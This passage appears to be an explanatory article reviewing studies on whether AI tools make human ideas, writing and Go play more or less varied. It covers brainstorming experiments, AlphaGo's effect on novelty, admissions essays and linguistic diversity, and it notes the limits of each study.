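Three researchers at the Wharton School reanalysed data from experiments in which Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to brainstorm with or without ChatGPT. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, ideas were significantly less varied with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. The result was extreme in one constrained task, which was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their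 toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people without ChatGPT were unique.

Different prompts may reduce the loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas. It concludes that the loss may come from giving everyone the same setup and need not be a fixed property of AI.

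Outside the laboratory, AI can also change how much people produce. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes research on an online art platform where AI-assisted artists' works were less novel on average, but the artists made so many more that they contributed more novel work in total. For example, an artist might go from 10 works, 2 of them novel, to 30 works, 3 of them novel. Someone who browses at random sees half as much novelty, while a curator who can find the novel works has more to choose from.

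### More varied ideas for a tyre

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues found that AI can increase the variety of ideas. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle and a pair of trousers. Before answering, the volunteers ranked some example ideas by creativity.

In the control group, the examples were the six most recent ideas from people earlier in the same chain. In the other groups, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. Each chain ran for 20 answers and then restarted. The researchers collected 3,414 answers.

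Ideas were more varied in the groups that saw many AI examples than in the control group. A diversity measurement from these groups exceeded one from the control group in about 65% of comparisons when the examples were labelled and 63% when they weren't (Cliff's delta of 0.31 and 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference). Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect. Automated scoring showed no difference in how creative the individual ideas were.

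This seems to have happened because the AI's ideas interrupted people's convergence on similar ideas. In the control group, the embedding distance between ideas fell by about 0.004 per step, or roughly 0.07 over a whole chain, as people saw and built on each other's answers. With many AI examples, it stayed almost level.

This baseline is very different from Doshi and Hauser's, where unassisted writers worked alone with nobody to copy. Ideas from people outside the chain might also have kept answers varied, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test this, so their result supports bringing outside ideas into a group more than it supports using AI in particular. Holzner and colleagues included the experiment in their review but not in their estimate for variety.

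### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed how professionals played before and after AlphaGo's win, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021.

They scored each move with KataGo, another superhuman program. If KataGo's best move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. They also calculated a novelty score for each game by finding the first move that made it different from every earlier game in the database and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first differs at move 10 therefore has a novelty score of 50.

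The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Novelty also rose, even though it becomes harder to play something new as the record of past games grows. Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.09.

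Players could have achieved this by memorising what the programs played, but several tests suggest that they did more:

- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved as well.
- Quality also rose after move 20, when nearly every game has reached a sequence that no player has seen before.
- When the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the record, dated just before the change, the rise in novelty hardly shrank.

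The study has no comparison group of players without access to AI, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed to the rise in novelty. The novelty score also counts the same position as new if players reach it through a different order of moves, which could hide players converging on one style. A second measure of novelty also rose, but players can make more novel moves without their styles becoming more varied.

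### Suggestions, feedback and choice

Seeing several suggestions doesn't guarantee variety. Writers who could request five story ideas wrote stories almost as similar to one another as those of writers who could request one, probably because all the ideas came from the same prompt. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, AI examples had a clear effect only when there were many of them, perhaps because a few could not outweigh the human examples.

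The kind of help may matter more. The AI in the story experiment offered a plot to follow, whereas a Go program can also evaluate a move that the player thought of. A player can quickly learn whether a strange move lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point or 20, which makes it easier to experiment. No program can judge a strange plot as reliably. Go players also have a reason to play differently from others, because opponents can prepare for familiar openings. These explanations are plausible but untested, since Shin and colleagues did not observe how players trained. An experiment could give one group of writers a tool that suggests plots and another group a tool that only criticises the writers' own plots.

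In all three studies people made the final choice, but the story writers could ask for a plot before they had one of their own. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested whether this matters by having people write metaphors. Their metaphors became more alike when AI helped them find ideas, but were about as varied as those written without AI when it only refined metaphors they had thought of themselves. Li and colleagues similarly found that a story with a human plan kept much of its distinctiveness through several later steps by a model.

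The metaphor study also found that people who wrote in a second language produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. They kept this advantage when AI refined their work but lost it when AI helped them find ideas.

### Changes in words and changes in ideas

Two texts can express the same idea in different words. "Losing the final taught me to persevere" and "defeat showed me the worth of grit" share few words, but a reader of college applications would recognise the same idea in both.

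In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the words became more varied, but the ideas became less varied, both within essays and between them. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of their richer vocabulary. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another version of the study, says the essays came from four US universities.

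The trend alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, which may have changed what applicants wrote about. The changes were largest among minority applicants, who might have been especially affected by the ruling. But Moon and colleagues ran three controlled experiments in which using AI also made words more varied and ideas less varied.

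In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) studied writing style using over 880,000 texts, some of which they had models rewrite. The rewrites kept the core content, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, equivalent to a drop of about 11% to 29% in standard deviation.

A rewriting test shows what models do to a whole text, but most people use AI more selectively. Techno-Science's *Does AI make the way we write increasingly similar?* reports that the researchers also compared collections of texts published before and after ChatGPT, and found that some forms of linguistic diversity declined as signs of AI use increased. The texts included speeches in the US Congress, which are weak evidence of how people talk because politicians often write them in advance.

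Research abstracts also now contain fewer traces of their authors' native languages, according to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026). When a model rewrote the abstracts, the traces weakened more than they had over time. The paper treats this larger drop as an upper bound on AI's current effect on published abstracts.

*AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Juzek of news articles in 34 languages, which looked at 20 words that AI favours in each language. These words became more frequent in 26 of the languages, with an average increase of 15.1%. Like the spread of "delve" on English web pages, this suggests that AI has influenced the wording of published text, either directly or through writers who picked up its habits. The study doesn't show that newspapers cover fewer subjects or express fewer opinions.

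### Culture over years and agents without editors

None of these studies measures culture as a whole over many years. Doshi and Hauser's writers each wrote one story, and the chains in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment ended after 20 answers. The Go data cover about five years after AlphaGo, but only for a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. The admissions essays are a single genre with new authors every year. De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, though only a few studies have tested this.

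Researchers could test Elgammal's claim that stagnation is already happening by comparing the variety and novelty of each year's new songs or novels from well before 2022 until well after. They would also need to estimate how much AI contributed to any decline, since publishers, streaming services and fashion can narrow culture too.

The studies also don't measure what agents produce without human selection, because people selected the ideas and decided which story, essay or move to put forward. The closest evidence comes from the story networks in which GPT-4o filled every position. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found that people's creativity ratings of these stories rose even as variety fell. Ratings did not improve in the networks with only people. An owner who judged such agents by ratings alone would see improvement and might never notice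 the loss of variety.
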